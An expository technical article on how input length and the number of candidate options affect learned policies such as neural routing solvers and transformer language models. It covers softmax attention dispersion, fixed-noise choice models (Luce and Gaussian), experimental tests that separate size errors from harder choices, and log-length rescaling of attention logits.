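# How input length and the number of options change the decisions of learned policies

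## What does it mean for a policy to be sensitive to the size of its input?

A learned policy is a trained model that maps an input to a choice. Many policies accept inputs of very different sizes. A route planner can take 20 customers or 100, and a language model can take a one-line question or a whole book. A policy is sensitive to input size when the quality of its choices depends on how the input's size compares with the sizes in its training data, apart from any effect of the problem's difficulty.

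Delivery routing shows how a policy can be sensitive to input size. In the capacitated vehicle routing problem, a vehicle must serve every customer's known demand over the shortest total distance, returning to the depot whenever it cannot carry enough for another stop. Lassoued, Tertia and colleagues (2026), in *From Comparison to Selection*, trained one policy on problems with 100 customers and another, with the same design and training procedure, on problems with 20. They then tested both on the same 10,000 problems of 20 customers each, set in a square with sides of length 1. The policy trained on 20 customers produced routes with an average total length of 6.480, while the one trained on 100 averaged 6.984, almost 8% longer. Most of what the policy learned on larger problems therefore carried over to smaller ones, but the difficulty of the test cannot explain the remaining gap, because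 both policies faced the same problems.

A candidate is one of the options the policy chooses among, here a customer the vehicle could visit next, and N is the number of candidates. Input length is the number of items the model reads before it decides. For the router, the items are the depot and the customers. For a language model, they are tokens, the words, word fragments and punctuation marks that software splits text into. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for its English and German text. A language model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can read at once.

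The training distribution is the range of inputs, with their relative frequencies, from which a developer draws training examples. These inputs have particular sizes, so for the policy trained on 100 customers, a problem with 20 had zero probability. Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the inputs a policy receives in use, and a size mismatch is one kind. A change in size usually changes other properties too. For example, 100 customers are more densely packed than 20 in the same square.

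Upscaling means using a policy on inputs larger than those it was trained on, and downscaling means using it on smaller ones. A native model, here the router trained on 20 customers, is a model of the same kind trained at the test size. In work on language models, the term is length generalisation, which *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) defines as the ability to generalise from shorter to longer inputs. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) note in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that graph researchers call the same thing size generalisation, and they count an input as out of distribution if it has more items than any training input. Both definitions cover only inputs larger than those in training, but the routing case above shows that an input can also be too small.

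### One attention step

Routers of this kind and transformer language models share one operation, attention, which combines information from however many items are present. The network holds a vector (a list of numbers) for every item. Learned matrices turn each item's vector into a key and a value, and another learned matrix produces a query, either from an item that the network is updating or, in a router, from the current state of the vehicle. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by the square root of the key's length, gives that item's logit, its raw score. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because they suspected that large dot products would leave the network with gradients too small to learn from. The softmax function then turns the logits $u_1, \dots, u_n$ into positive weights that sum to one:

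$$a_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

Take three items, keys of length 4 and the query (2, 0, 2, 0):

| Item | Key | Dot product | Logit | $e^{\text{logit}}$ | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (1, 0) |
| B | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 1) |
| C | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |

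Dividing each exponential by their total, 11.11, gives the weights. The output is 0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 1) + 0.090 × (1, 1) = (0.755, 0.335), which is mostly A, with some B and a little C.

Adding a fourth item with a logit of 0 raises the total to 12.11 and lowers A's weight to 0.610, although A's own key and logit have not changed. This is a small example of the flattening that Veličković and colleagues call dispersion. A full network runs many such attention steps, several in parallel within a layer, and the layers run in sequence.

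### How scores become a choice

In the example, the weights blended values. A pointer decoder, the part of the router that makes the choice, instead uses them as the probabilities of picking each item. Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015), in *Pointer Networks*, started from networks whose output layer had a fixed number of possible answers. Those networks needed a separate model for every input size if the answer had to be one of the input items. A pointer network stops at the softmax, which gives one probability per item, so the number of possible answers changes with the input.

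Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2018), in *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!*, built the router that Lassoued and colleagues later took as their reference. An encoder turns each customer's coordinates and demand into a vector of 128 numbers and passes all the vectors through three attention layers. It then averages the final vectors into one summary of the problem, which is the simplest form of pooling (combining many item vectors into one). At every stop, the decoder joins this summary to the vector of the last place visited and the vehicle's remaining capacity, and makes a query from the result. An attention step over the permitted stops refines the query. The decoder then compares the query with every key again, squeezes the scores into the range −10 to 10, and masks any customer already served or with a demand larger than the remaining capacity by setting its score to minus infinity.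 A softmax over the remaining scores gives the probability of each stop, and the policy either takes the most probable stop or samples one.

With the logits in the table, the pointer would pick A with probability 0.665. After the vehicle visits A, the mask removes it from the candidates. If the logits for B and C stay at 1 and 0, B's probability becomes 0.731 and C's becomes 0.269. The network uses the same weights to choose among three candidates and then between two.

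### Why any size fits, and why that promises little

No learned matrix has a dimension that depends on the number of items. The matrix that makes keys maps one vector to one key, and the network applies it once per item, whether there are 21 items or 101. The layers between attention steps process each position separately and identically, as Vaswani and colleagues describe. The average divides by the number of items present, and the softmax normalises over all their scores. So a router trained on 100 customers runs unchanged on 20 or 2,000, with no error message unless the computer runs out of memory. Language models also need a signal that marks each token's position. Vaswani and colleagues built theirs from sine and cosine waves, partly because these might let the model extrapolate to sequences longer than those in training.

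A network can run on any input size that the shapes of its matrices allow, but this is no evidence that its output will be good, as early results showed. Vinyals and colleagues trained a pointer network on sets of 5 to 50 points to find convex hulls, the polygon that a rubber band would form around a set of points. It got the polygon exactly right in 69.6% of cases at 50 points, 50.3% at 100, 22.1% at 200 and 1.3% at 500. This decline reflects both the unfamiliar sizes and the greater difficulty of larger sets, since a single wrong corner makes the whole answer wrong. Even at 500 points, the network's polygons covered 99.2% of the correct area. Difficulty is a weaker explanation for the results on tours through a set of cities, where two networks were compared at the same size. At 50 cities, a network trained on optimal tours of 5 to 20 cities produced tours with an average length of 7.66,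 while a network trained at 50 cities averaged 6.09, even though its training tours came from an approximate algorithm. Kool and colleagues also found that the quality of their routing model fell as the test size moved away from the training size, and concluded that the models specialise.

Why would training allow this? The training data may simply not say what to do elsewhere. Consider two rules, one that picks the highest-scoring item and one that picks the highest-scoring item among the first 100. On every input of up to 100 items they make the same choice, so no amount of such data can favour one over the other. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, give this idea a precise form for a simplified class of transformers, with limited numerical precision and no position signals. They keep apart two questions: whether a model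 does well on new inputs with the same spread of lengths as its training data, and whether it does well on longer ones. A good answer to the first settles nothing about the second. They prove that there is a length C, which depends on the size of the networks, their precision and the vocabulary, such that two networks that agree on every input up to length C agree on all inputs whatsoever. When training inputs are shorter than C, the theorem offers no assurance about longer ones. When they are only just longer, an assurance exists but needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with C. (C is an upper bound, so a network may well extrapolate from shorter training inputs. Nothing in the theorem guarantees that it will.)

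Networks can fail to generalize across sizes even on simple tasks. *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) considers counting the edges of a graph, the links between its nodes, which a one-layer network can do correctly at every size. If the training dataset lacks enough variety, however, training ends in a solution that fails at other sizes, with probability 1 over the random starting weights. To see how this could happen, suppose that every training graph has 20 nodes. Then "the number of edges" and "the number of edges plus the number of nodes minus 20" give the same answer on all the training data, but different answers on any smaller or larger graph. This is why a network can fail on smaller graphs as well as larger ones. The standard methods of keeping weights small don't solve the problem, because the correct solution generally isn't the one with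 the smallest weights.

### Candidates, tokens and history

"Size" is also ambiguous because it can mean the number of candidates, the number of tokens or items the model reads, or the length of the history of steps.

Kool and colleagues' router keeps input length, number of candidates and length of history fairly separate. With 20 customers, the encoder reads 21 items once: the customers and the depot. The number of candidates starts at 20 and shrinks as the mask removes customers, until only a stop or two remains near the end. The history gets longer with every visit but does not lengthen the input, because the decoder takes in only the last stop and the remaining capacity, while the mask records everything else. How much of the history the decoder takes in is a design choice. Kool and colleagues contrast their router for simple tours, which takes in the first and last stops, with a concurrent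 model by Deudon and colleagues that takes in the last three.

In a language model, input length and the number of options are easy to confuse because everything enters as tokens. Four options of 200 tokens each fill 800 tokens of the prompt, and so do forty options of 20 tokens each. A software agent that keeps a record of its steps in the prompt may face the same four options after fifty steps as it did at the first, but with a far longer input. An experimenter who adds options to a prompt usually adds tokens as well, and has to compensate, for example by shortening the descriptions or padding the smaller list, to learn which of the two made the decisions worse.

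Policies also differ in whether their output layer grows with the number of options. A pointer decoder's final softmax runs over the candidates, so each candidate adds a term. A language model that answers with the letter or name of an option has a final softmax over its vocabulary, whose size is fixed. If more options make such a model choose worse, the cause must be either how its attention layers process the longer, more crowded input or that the choice itself is harder.

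### Whose training sizes are known

Training size and test size are easy to compare for routers. Kool and colleagues trained policies at 20, 50 and 100 customers. Lassoued and colleagues used the same sizes, so they could test each policy at the other two sizes against models trained at those sizes. Research on rankers, which order lists of documents or products, generally also reports the length of the training lists.

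Developers of commercial language models publish the context window, which is the maximum input size, but mostly do not publish how long the training inputs were or how many options a training question typically offered. If such a model chooses badly from 200 options, users cannot look up whether 200 lies outside its training distribution. They can only infer a mismatch from the pattern of errors. Even full disclosure might not settle the question. In *Extrapolation by Association*, small transformers trained on a task with short inputs failed at longer ones, but succeeded when training also included a related task with long inputs. If large models behave similarly, the training sizes that matter for one kind of choice may include those of quite different tasks.

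## How can a size error be told apart from a harder choice?

Users who don't know a policy's training sizes can test for a size error by adding options and measuring accuracy, but they first need to know how much accuracy should fall from the harder choice alone. Accuracy usually falls as the list grows, and it would fall even for a policy that isn't sensitive to size, because each extra wrong option is another chance to make a mistake.

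### How far accuracy falls when nothing in the chooser changes

A fixed-noise chooser is a reference model of choice that scores every candidate with some error, and whose scoring of each candidate does not depend on N. Its simplest form follows from the choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Suppose that someone choosing from a menu of ten drinks picks tea with probability 0.2 and coffee with probability 0.3. Under the axiom, if only those two drinks remain, the person picks tea with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4. Luce proved that choices obey the axiom exactly when every item has a positive weight $v_i$ that stays the same in every set S, a result set out by Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*:

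$$P(i \text{ from } S) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_{j \in S} v_j}$$

This is the softmax again, with $e^{\text{logit}}$ as the weight. Now let one candidate be right, with weight w, and give each of the N − 1 wrong candidates a weight of 1:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{w}{w + N - 1}$$

When w = 148, meaning the right answer's logit is 5 points above every wrong answer's, accuracy is 97% at N = 5 and 48% at N = 160. The chooser has not changed, since in both cases it is 148 times as likely to pick the right answer as any particular wrong one. Accuracy falls because there are 4 wrong answers at N = 5 and 159 at N = 160.

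Where is the noise in this formula? Yellott gives a proof, due to Holman and Marley, that the same probabilities arise if the chooser adds an independent random error to the logarithm of each weight and takes the highest total, provided that the errors follow a double exponential distribution. The proof amounts to a race. Each candidate has an alarm that rings at a random moment, at an average rate equal to its weight, and the first to ring wins. Adding candidates leaves the right answer's alarm alone but makes it more likely that another one rings first. (The errors can vary between questions instead of between repeated attempts, so a language model that always gives the same answer to the same question can still behave like this.)

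The second form of the fixed-noise chooser uses errors from the normal, or Gaussian, distribution, the familiar bell curve. It comes from signal detection theory, which models how an observer picks out a signal against background noise. Swets and Birdsall (1956), in *The human use of information*, extended the theory from two alternatives to several. In an m-alternative forced-choice task, m is the number of candidates, one of which contains the signal, and the observer has to choose one. Wrong candidates have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while the right one has mean d′ and the same standard deviation. The observer is correct if the right candidate's score beats all the others. If the errors are independent, the chance of this is a product, as Knoblauch, in *dprime.mAFC*, the documentation for a statistical function, explains: the likelihood that the right candidate scores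 x, times the likelihood that each of the others scores less than x. Adding up over all values of x gives

$$P(\text{correct}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x - d')\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the area under it to the left of x. The integral has no simple solution for general N, and psychologists long relied on published tables such as the one by Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d’ for M-alternative forced choice*. Setting d′ to 3.42 makes this chooser match the Luce form at N = 5:

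| N | Blind guessing | Luce form, w = 148 | Gaussian form, d′ = 3.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 99% | 99% |
| 5 | 20% | 97% | 97% |
| 20 | 5% | 89% | 92% |
| 160 | 0.6% | 48% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 13% | 57% |

The Gaussian fall is gentler because very large errors are much rarer under the bell curve. The right answer loses when the highest wrong score exceeds its own, and that highest wrong score rises as N grows. With 4 wrong candidates, it lies about one standard deviation above the wrong candidates' average in both forms. With 159, it lies about 4.0 standard deviations above that average in the Luce form, which has double exponential errors. The right answer's average lead there is 3.9, so it wins only about half the time. In the Gaussian form, the highest wrong score lies only about 2.7 standard deviations above the average, well below the right answer's lead of 3.4.

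### Why the expected curve does not settle the matter

Results at small N can hardly show whether the Luce or the Gaussian form applies, and the two predict very different accuracies at large N. Suppose we measure a policy at N = 5, work out w, and treat any accuracy below the predicted curve at N = 160 as a size error. If the policy scores 60% at N = 160, it is well above the Luce prediction and well below the Gaussian one, so whether we find a size error depends on which form we assumed. Yellott recounts that Luce published a table in which the two forms gave nearly identical predictions for pairs. *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses* (2019) reports a related limit on the Rasch model, a logistic model of test answers, which approximates the detection model well only while the number of alternatives is small and fixed.

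Sampling error also makes the Luce prediction unreliable when it is based on an accuracy near 100%. On 200 questions, a true accuracy of 97.4% has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. If the accuracy measured at N = 5 is one standard error too low, at 96.3%, the predicted accuracy at N = 160 is 40%. If it is one standard error too high, at 98.5%, the prediction is 62%. The estimate of w is much steadier when it is made at a value of N where the policy is right about half the time.

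Both formulas also assume that all wrong candidates are equally tempting. If they differ, the N − 1 in the Luce form becomes the sum of their weights, and a hundred absurd options may add less to this sum than one plausible option. Language-model agents, for example, often choose from a shortlist, a small set of tools selected beforehand. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, ranked tools by how closely their descriptions matched a request. They built sets of 20, 50 and 100 tools from the right tool and the hardest distractors. The right tool ranked first about 59% of the time at all three sizes. The most likely reason is that the set of 20 already contained the most tempting wrong tools, so the extra 80 rarely ranked first. Adding the easiest distractors first could make the right tool's share of first places fall steeply under the same ranking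 method.

Even a large fall in accuracy as N grows is weak evidence of a size error unless the experiment removes the difficulty of the choice or holds it constant.

### Comparison with a native model

The most direct way to do this is to give the same problems to a native model. Lassoued and colleagues measure the difference as a gap. For a model trained on size a and tested on size b,

$$\text{Gap}(a, b) = \frac{\text{cost}(a, b) - \text{cost}(b, b)}{\text{cost}(b, b)}$$

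where cost(a, b) is that model's average cost, here the route length, and cost(b, b) is the native model's. (For accuracy, where higher is better, the subtraction goes the other way round.) For the router trained on 100 customers and tested on 20, the gap is 7.77%. Harder problems raise both costs, so difficulty alone cannot open a gap between two equally good models. Lassoued and colleagues also fixed the vehicle's capacity at 30 units for every problem size, whereas Kool and colleagues had let capacity grow with the number of customers. Without this step, a gap could have come from the unfamiliar vehicle.

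A gap does not show whether the policy performs poorly because of the number of customers or because of how closely they are packed.

The gap also depends on how good the native model is, meaning the one trained at the test size. Lassoued and colleagues replaced the router's attention encoder with GraphSAGE, which updates each customer using the plain average of all the others. On 100-customer problems, the GraphSAGE version trained on 50 customers beat the one trained on 100, for a gap of −1.29%. But the GraphSAGE models were weak at their own training sizes, with routes 2.4% to 4.2% longer than the standard router's. When trained on 20 customers and tested on 100, GraphSAGE had a smaller gap than the standard router (2.17% against 5.23%) but produced longer routes (25.705 against 25.408). A small gap can therefore mean that the native model is poor, so the gap needs to be read alongside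 the absolute route lengths.

Outsiders mostly can't make this comparison for large commercial language models, because only the developer can train a second copy on questions with 200 options. They have to rely on changing the input instead.

### Correction for chance

Accuracy may fall as options are added partly because random guesses are right less often. Suppose that a policy always answers half the questions correctly and guesses at random on the rest. Its expected accuracy is 75% with two options, 62.5% with four and 50.5% with a hundred. A common correction computes (P − 1/N)/(1 − 1/N), where P is accuracy and N is the number of options, so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. The policy then scores 0.5 at every N.

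The fixed-noise chooser's accuracy still declines after correction for chance. Its rescaled score in the Luce form falls from 0.97 at N = 5 to 0.48 at N = 160. Its raw accuracy falls by nearly the same amount, because it was rarely right by luck. Correction for chance rules out lucky guesses as the explanation for a fall, but it does not rule out the main alternative, which is that the choice became harder.

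Whether a policy appears to get better or worse as options are added can depend on how its score is corrected for chance. Repantis and colleagues use a measure called bits over random, the base-2 logarithm of the observed success rate divided by the random one. For a policy that makes one pick, the random rate is 1/N. The Luce chooser scores 2.28 bits at N = 5 and 6.27 bits at N = 160, so it appears to improve by 4 bits while its accuracy halves from 97% to 48%. Both scores are correct, since being right 48% of the time with 160 options is more selective than being right 97% of the time with 5, but the same policy produces both.

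Repantis and colleagues use the measure to judge how long a shortlist should be, and it suits that purpose. If one of N tools is right, a random shortlist of K tools includes it with probability K/N. With 500 tools, a shortlist of 100 would include the right one by chance 20% of the time and a shortlist of 3 only 0.6% of the time, so equal raw success rates would not mean equally good selection. To diagnose a size error, though, an experimenter needs to compare the corrected score with the score of a native model or a fixed-noise chooser at the same N.

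### Padding the input and moving the answer

Padding the prompt with irrelevant text makes the input longer without changing the candidates, so a fixed-noise chooser's accuracy would stay the same. If a policy's accuracy reliably falls, neither a harder choice nor a larger N can be the cause. The cause may still be something other than length, because the padding might contain something distracting or separate the question from the options. Experimenters can check for this by varying the kind of padding and where they put it. The test also doesn't show how a policy handles a large N, since a policy might choose well among four options in a very long prompt and still fail with two hundred.

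The position of the right answer can also change as the list grows. Imagine a policy that finds the right answer 90% of the time when it is among the first ten options and 50% of the time when it comes later. With ten options, the policy scores 90%. With forty, and the right answer equally likely to be anywhere, it scores (10 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.5)/40 = 60%. An experimenter who varied only N might blame the drop on the number of options. Moving the right answer through every position while keeping N and the total length fixed shows how accuracy depends on position. It also removes the advantage a policy can gain from habitually picking, say, the first option.

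A fixed-noise chooser ignores position, so a policy whose accuracy depends on position isn't one. But a bias towards early options could exist at every size, including the training sizes, and it would then be a defect of the policy but not a size error. Repeating the rotation at several values of N separates the two, because a size error should change accuracy within the same positions. For example, accuracy might drop even for answers in the first ten places when the list grows from ten to forty options. Some of that drop would still come from the thirty extra competitors.

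### Adding an irrelevant candidate

The last test measures the preference between two candidates instead of accuracy. Suppose a policy picks A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time. The experimenter adds a third candidate, C, which should have no bearing on whether A is better than B, and the policy picks it 20% of the time. Under Luce's axiom, the probabilities of A and B shrink in proportion, to 60% and 20%, so the odds between them stay at 3 to 1, a property economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. If A and B instead end up at 40% each, C has changed the comparison between them. This can easily happen in an attention network, because the vectors for A and B are built from everything in the input, including C.

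A change in the odds rules out the Luce form with fixed weights, but not every chooser with fixed noise. Yellott proved that, among models with independent errors from a single distribution, only double exponential errors satisfy Luce's axiom when choices involve three or more items. The Gaussian chooser in the table favours the right answer over a given wrong one by about 130 to 1 at N = 2 and about 500 to 1 at N = 160, even though its scoring does not change. A rise in the odds may therefore be harmless. A fall is stronger evidence of a size error, because softmax flattening would produce one, while neither the Luce form nor the Gaussian chooser does in this set-up.

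A stricter version of the test does not depend on the shape of the errors. Suppose a policy adds an independent error from one distribution to each candidate's underlying score and picks the highest total. In every set, it will choose a higher-scoring candidate more often than a lower-scoring one, and adding a candidate will never make an existing one more likely to be chosen. A policy that chooses A more often than B until C is added, and then chooses B more often, breaks the first rule, so it cannot be choosing this way. However, mild flattening passes this test because it weakens preferences without reversing them.

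Yellott also discusses enlarging the whole set evenly. Someone choosing among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk should presumably be just as likely to end up with coffee if there are k identical servings of each. He showed that, of the models with independent errors, only the double exponential one guarantees this. A learned policy can be tested in the same way by duplicating the entire list, which multiplies N but keeps the mix of good and bad options constant. The chance of picking some copy of the right answer stays the same in the Luce form and rises in the Gaussian form. A fall is therefore evidence against both, though the cause may be the repeated options themselves, which few training inputs would have contained.

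Testing independence on every set is impractical, since 20 candidates form more than a million sets of two or more. The classical tests of Luce's rule need either all sets or all pairs, but *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) gives conditions that work for any collection of sets in the data. Experimenters should also choose an A and a B that the policy picks about equally often, because odds of 148 to 1 take thousands of trials to measure.

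Whether an added option is irrelevant depends on the task. A new customer next to A can make A the better next stop for a delivery vehicle, so a good router should change its preference. An added option in an exam question can likewise reveal what the question is about. Even if the added option is irrelevant, a changed preference shows only that the options influence one another's scores, which may happen with three options as much as with three hundred. To link the change to size, the experimenter has to add the same option to short and long lists and see whether the effect grows, ideally on a policy whose training sizes are known.

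## Why does attention spread out as the input grows, and can rescaling sharpen it again?

Each item added to the input reduces the softmax weight of the others, just as adding the fourth item reduced A's weight in the first worked example. Veličković and colleagues proved that if the logits stay within fixed limits, every weight shrinks towards zero as the input grows.

### The proof in steps

Suppose that every logit lies between a lowest value m and a highest value M, however many items there are. The difference δ = M − m is the spread. In the softmax formula for item k's weight, the top of the fraction is at most $e^M$. The bottom has n terms, each at least $e^m$, so it is at least $n e^m$. The weight is therefore at most $e^M/(n e^m)$, which equals $e^{\delta}/n$. Exchanging M and m gives the smallest value the weight can take:

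$$\frac{1}{n}e^{-\delta} \le a_k \le \frac{1}{n}e^{\delta}$$

The spread doesn't depend on n, so doubling the number of items halves both limits. Every item's weight, including that of the item that matters most to the task, has to shrink in proportion to 1/n.

Many networks divide the logits by a number called the temperature, θ, before the softmax. A low temperature increases the differences between logits and makes the weights sharper. Dividing by θ changes δ to δ/θ in the formula, so the proof still holds for any fixed temperature above zero.

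How soon the weights flatten depends on the spread. Veličković and colleagues gave Gemma 2B, a small open language model from Google, a file of about 4,000 tokens of program code. They measured the spread in each of its attention heads, the separate attention steps that run in parallel within a layer, and found an average of 5.69. A head gives one item the most weight when that item's logit is at the top of the range and all the others are at the bottom:

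$$a_{\max} = \frac{e^{\delta}}{e^{\delta} + n - 1}$$

With δ = 5.69, $e^{\delta}$ is about 296. The largest possible attention weight on one item is then 0.95 for n = 16 items, 0.5 for about 297, 0.22 for 1,024 and 0.02 for 16,384.

However, the spread varies widely between heads. The narrowest in Gemma 2B was 2.28, which lets a head put at most 0.39 of its weight on one item out of 16. The widest was 14.78, enough to keep more than half the weight on one item among two million. In the larger Gemma 7B, one head reached 32.74, enough to do the same among far more tokens than any model reads. The lemma implies that attention in every head disperses once the input is long enough, but for some heads that length exceeds any realistic input.

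### Why the logits have limits

Veličković and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed vocabulary cannot escape the lemma by raising its logits indefinitely as the input grows. The vocabulary is finite, so the vectors that enter the first layer come from a finite list. An attention step outputs a weighted average of value vectors, which always lies in their convex hull, however many there are. The layers between attention steps apply a continuous function to each vector separately, and a continuous function maps a closed, bounded region to another such region. At every layer, the vectors therefore stay within a region whose size depends on the trained weights and not on n. The queries and keys are computed from these vectors, so their dot products have fixed limits too.

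The proof only requires the input vectors to lie in a closed, bounded region, and a finite vocabulary is one way to ensure this. A delivery router has no vocabulary, but its customers' coordinates lie in the unit square, so the same reasoning applies.

Veličković and colleagues show that the gap between a head's largest and smallest logits cannot exceed a limit set by the norms of the query and key matrices and the lengths of the vectors they multiply. Many transformers rescale those vectors to a standard length just before attention, so a sharper head needs matrices with larger norms. Training does little to increase these norms, because the gradient fades once the attention weights are already sharp at the training size. To put 0.95 of its attention on one item among 16, a head needs that item's logit to exceed all the others by 5.65. The required lead rises to 9.87 among 1,024 items and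 12.65 among 16,384, but training on 16 items barely rewards leads that large.

### From flat weights to wrong choices

Flat weights don't always produce a wrong choice. If the softmax is the last step and the policy takes the most probable candidate, it chooses the one with the highest logit, even if that candidate's probability is tiny. The final scores in Kool and colleagues' router can also differ by up to 20, which is enough for a softmax to stay sharp over hundreds of millions of stops.

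The harm comes from the earlier attention steps, where the weights blend values. Veličković and colleagues consider a network that has to report the largest item in an input with one large item, a, and n − 1 copies of a smaller item, b. Its attention head outputs a blend of a and b, and as n grows, the blend approaches the output for an input that contains only b. Computers round numbers, so at some size the two outputs become identical and the network must get one of the inputs wrong. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format with a relative step of 1/128, a head with a spread of 5.69 reaches that point by about 38,000 items. The network may wrongly switch its answer from a to b well before then.

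Flattening can also spread from layer to layer. If a head's output is close to a plain average, different items receive nearly the same update, and their logits in the next layer move closer together. Most transformers limit this by adding each item's own vector back after every attention step. Flattening across layers can still weaken a policy's preference between two candidates, whereas a single softmax would leave that preference unchanged.

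Veličković and colleagues observed dispersion in a network with one attention head, which they trained on a task called max retrieval. Each item has a random priority between 0 and 1 and belongs to one of ten classes, and the network must name the class of the item with the highest priority. The training inputs held 5 to 16 items. Averaged over ten training runs, accuracy was 98.6% at 16 items, 94.3% at 64, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384, where random guessing would score 10%. The attention weights were concentrated on the highest-priority item at 16 items and became visibly flatter as the number of items repeatedly doubled.

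Some of this fall happens because the choice gets harder with more items. With n items, the average distance between the two highest priorities is 1/(n + 1), which is about 0.06 for 16 items and 0.001 for 1,024. Even a network with perfectly sharp attention would therefore confuse the top two more often. The experiment had no model trained at 1,024 items, so it cannot separate this effect from that of attention spreading out.

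### How many tokens attention needs in real models

Do language models rely on more tokens as the context grows? Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, measured this by deletion. At every head and for every query, they kept only the N tokens with the highest weights and set the other weights to zero. They then looked for the smallest N that raised the model's average prediction loss by no more than 5%. The model always predicted the same final 128 tokens of each document, while the text before them got longer. On web text, they found:

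| Model | 256 tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10 | 17 | 32 | 57 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16 | 31 | 43 | 78 |
| Gemma-7B | 76 | 150 | 280 | 504 |

Across two collections of text, an eightfold increase in context raised the number of tokens the models needed by a factor of 4.1 to 6.6. The number would have stayed the same if each head had focused on a fixed handful of tokens, and grown about eightfold if the weights had flattened completely. The share of the context that the models needed fell, from 3.9% to 2.8% for Llama. All three models accept at least 8,192 tokens, so this growth was well within the sizes they were built for and isn't evidence of a size mismatch. The longer context also improved the models' predictions, which suggests that some of the extra tokens were useful.

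A second experiment therefore kept the useful information fixed. The models answered questions that depended on one supporting fact, and Mudarisov and colleagues surrounded the fact with up to about 4,000 tokens of background text. As the background grew, the fact's tokens received less weight and appeared less often among the 64 tokens with the highest weights. Oddly, any single background token became *less* likely to outrank a supporting token. But there were so many more background tokens that the total number ranked above the fact still rose. A simple formula describes this. If K tokens are needed out of L, and each of the others has a probability p of scoring above the weakest needed one, then the model must keep on average

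$$K + (L - K)\,p$$

tokens to recover them all. With 10 needed tokens, p = 0.02 and L = 500, this is about 20. If p halves to 0.01 while L rises to 4,000, it is about 50.

Deleting tokens removes their attention weight, which makes the blended vector smaller even when the right tokens remain. This is partly why models need as many tokens as they do. When Mudarisov and colleagues rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one again, the models often needed far fewer. Dispersion can therefore cause two problems, a smaller output vector and a worse ranking of tokens, and fixing one may not fix the other.

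### Multiplying the logits by log n

The leads of 5.65, 9.87 and 12.65 calculated above grow with the logarithm of n. This suggests a simple remedy of multiplying all the logits by a factor that grows at the same rate.

*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) proposed multiplying attention logits by log n, where n is the input length. Hahn had proved in 2020 that changing one input symbol changes a transformer's output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Chiang and Cholak studied this effect on a very easy task, deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s begins with a 1. They built a network by hand that gives the first symbol a logit of c and every other position a logit of 0, so the first symbol's weight is $e^c/(e^c + n - 1)$, which falls towards zero as n grows. The network was right on every string they tested, up to length 1,000, but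 its confidence fell towards 50% as the strings got longer. Trained networks did worse, and could fail outright on strings longer than those in training. Multiplying the logits by log n turns $e^c$ into $n^c$, so for any c above 1 the first symbol's weight rises towards one. This fixed the problem with long strings and also helped translation models handle sentences longer than those in training.

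A common version of log-size scaling uses the factor log n / log n_train, where n_train is the training size. The factor equals 1 at the training size, so the network behaves there exactly as before. The table applies it to a head trained on 16 items. One item leads all the others by the stated amount:

| n | Factor | Lead 5.69, unscaled | Lead 5.69, scaled | Lead 2, unscaled | Lead 2, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
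| 16 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1,024 | 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.999 | 0.007 | 0.13 |
| 16,384 | 3.5 | 0.02 | 0.9999 | 0.0005 | 0.06 |

If an item's lead is greater than log 16 (about 2.77), the scaling more than cancels the dispersion, and the item's weight ends up higher than it was in training. With a smaller lead, the scaling only slows the decline in weight.

Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, lets each head learn where this line lies. Scalable-Softmax multiplies the logits by s log n, where s is a number that each head learns in training:

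$$a_i = \frac{n^{s u_i}}{\sum_j n^{s u_j}}$$

As n grows, an item gets nearly all the weight if its logit exceeds the next largest by more than 1/s. If all the logits lie within 1/s of one another, the weight spreads over the whole input, so a head can still average when no item stands out.

Nakanishi arrived at the logarithm by experiment. He trained a language model with 162 million parameters and let it learn a separate multiplier for every context size up to 1,024 tokens. The learned multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve. He then trained models of this size with ordinary softmax and with Scalable-Softmax, which added only 144 parameters, and tested them on texts much longer than the 1,024-token training length. In one test, the model had to recall a seven-digit number from a sentence hidden in a long text. The Scalable-Softmax model recalled the number fairly reliably even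 at about ten times the training length, while the ordinary model failed beyond short contexts.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dispersion, because Nakanishi also changed a setting of the models' position signals by a factor of 50, without further training, to let them read longer texts. The ordinary model then became worse even at lengths it had been trained on, so part of its failure came from the altered position signals. A model that switched to Scalable-Softmax after training recalled the number better than the ordinary model but far worse than one trained with it from the start, and its predictions on short texts got worse. Switching for the last eighth of training brought the prediction loss close to that of the model trained with it throughout, but recall was still much worse.

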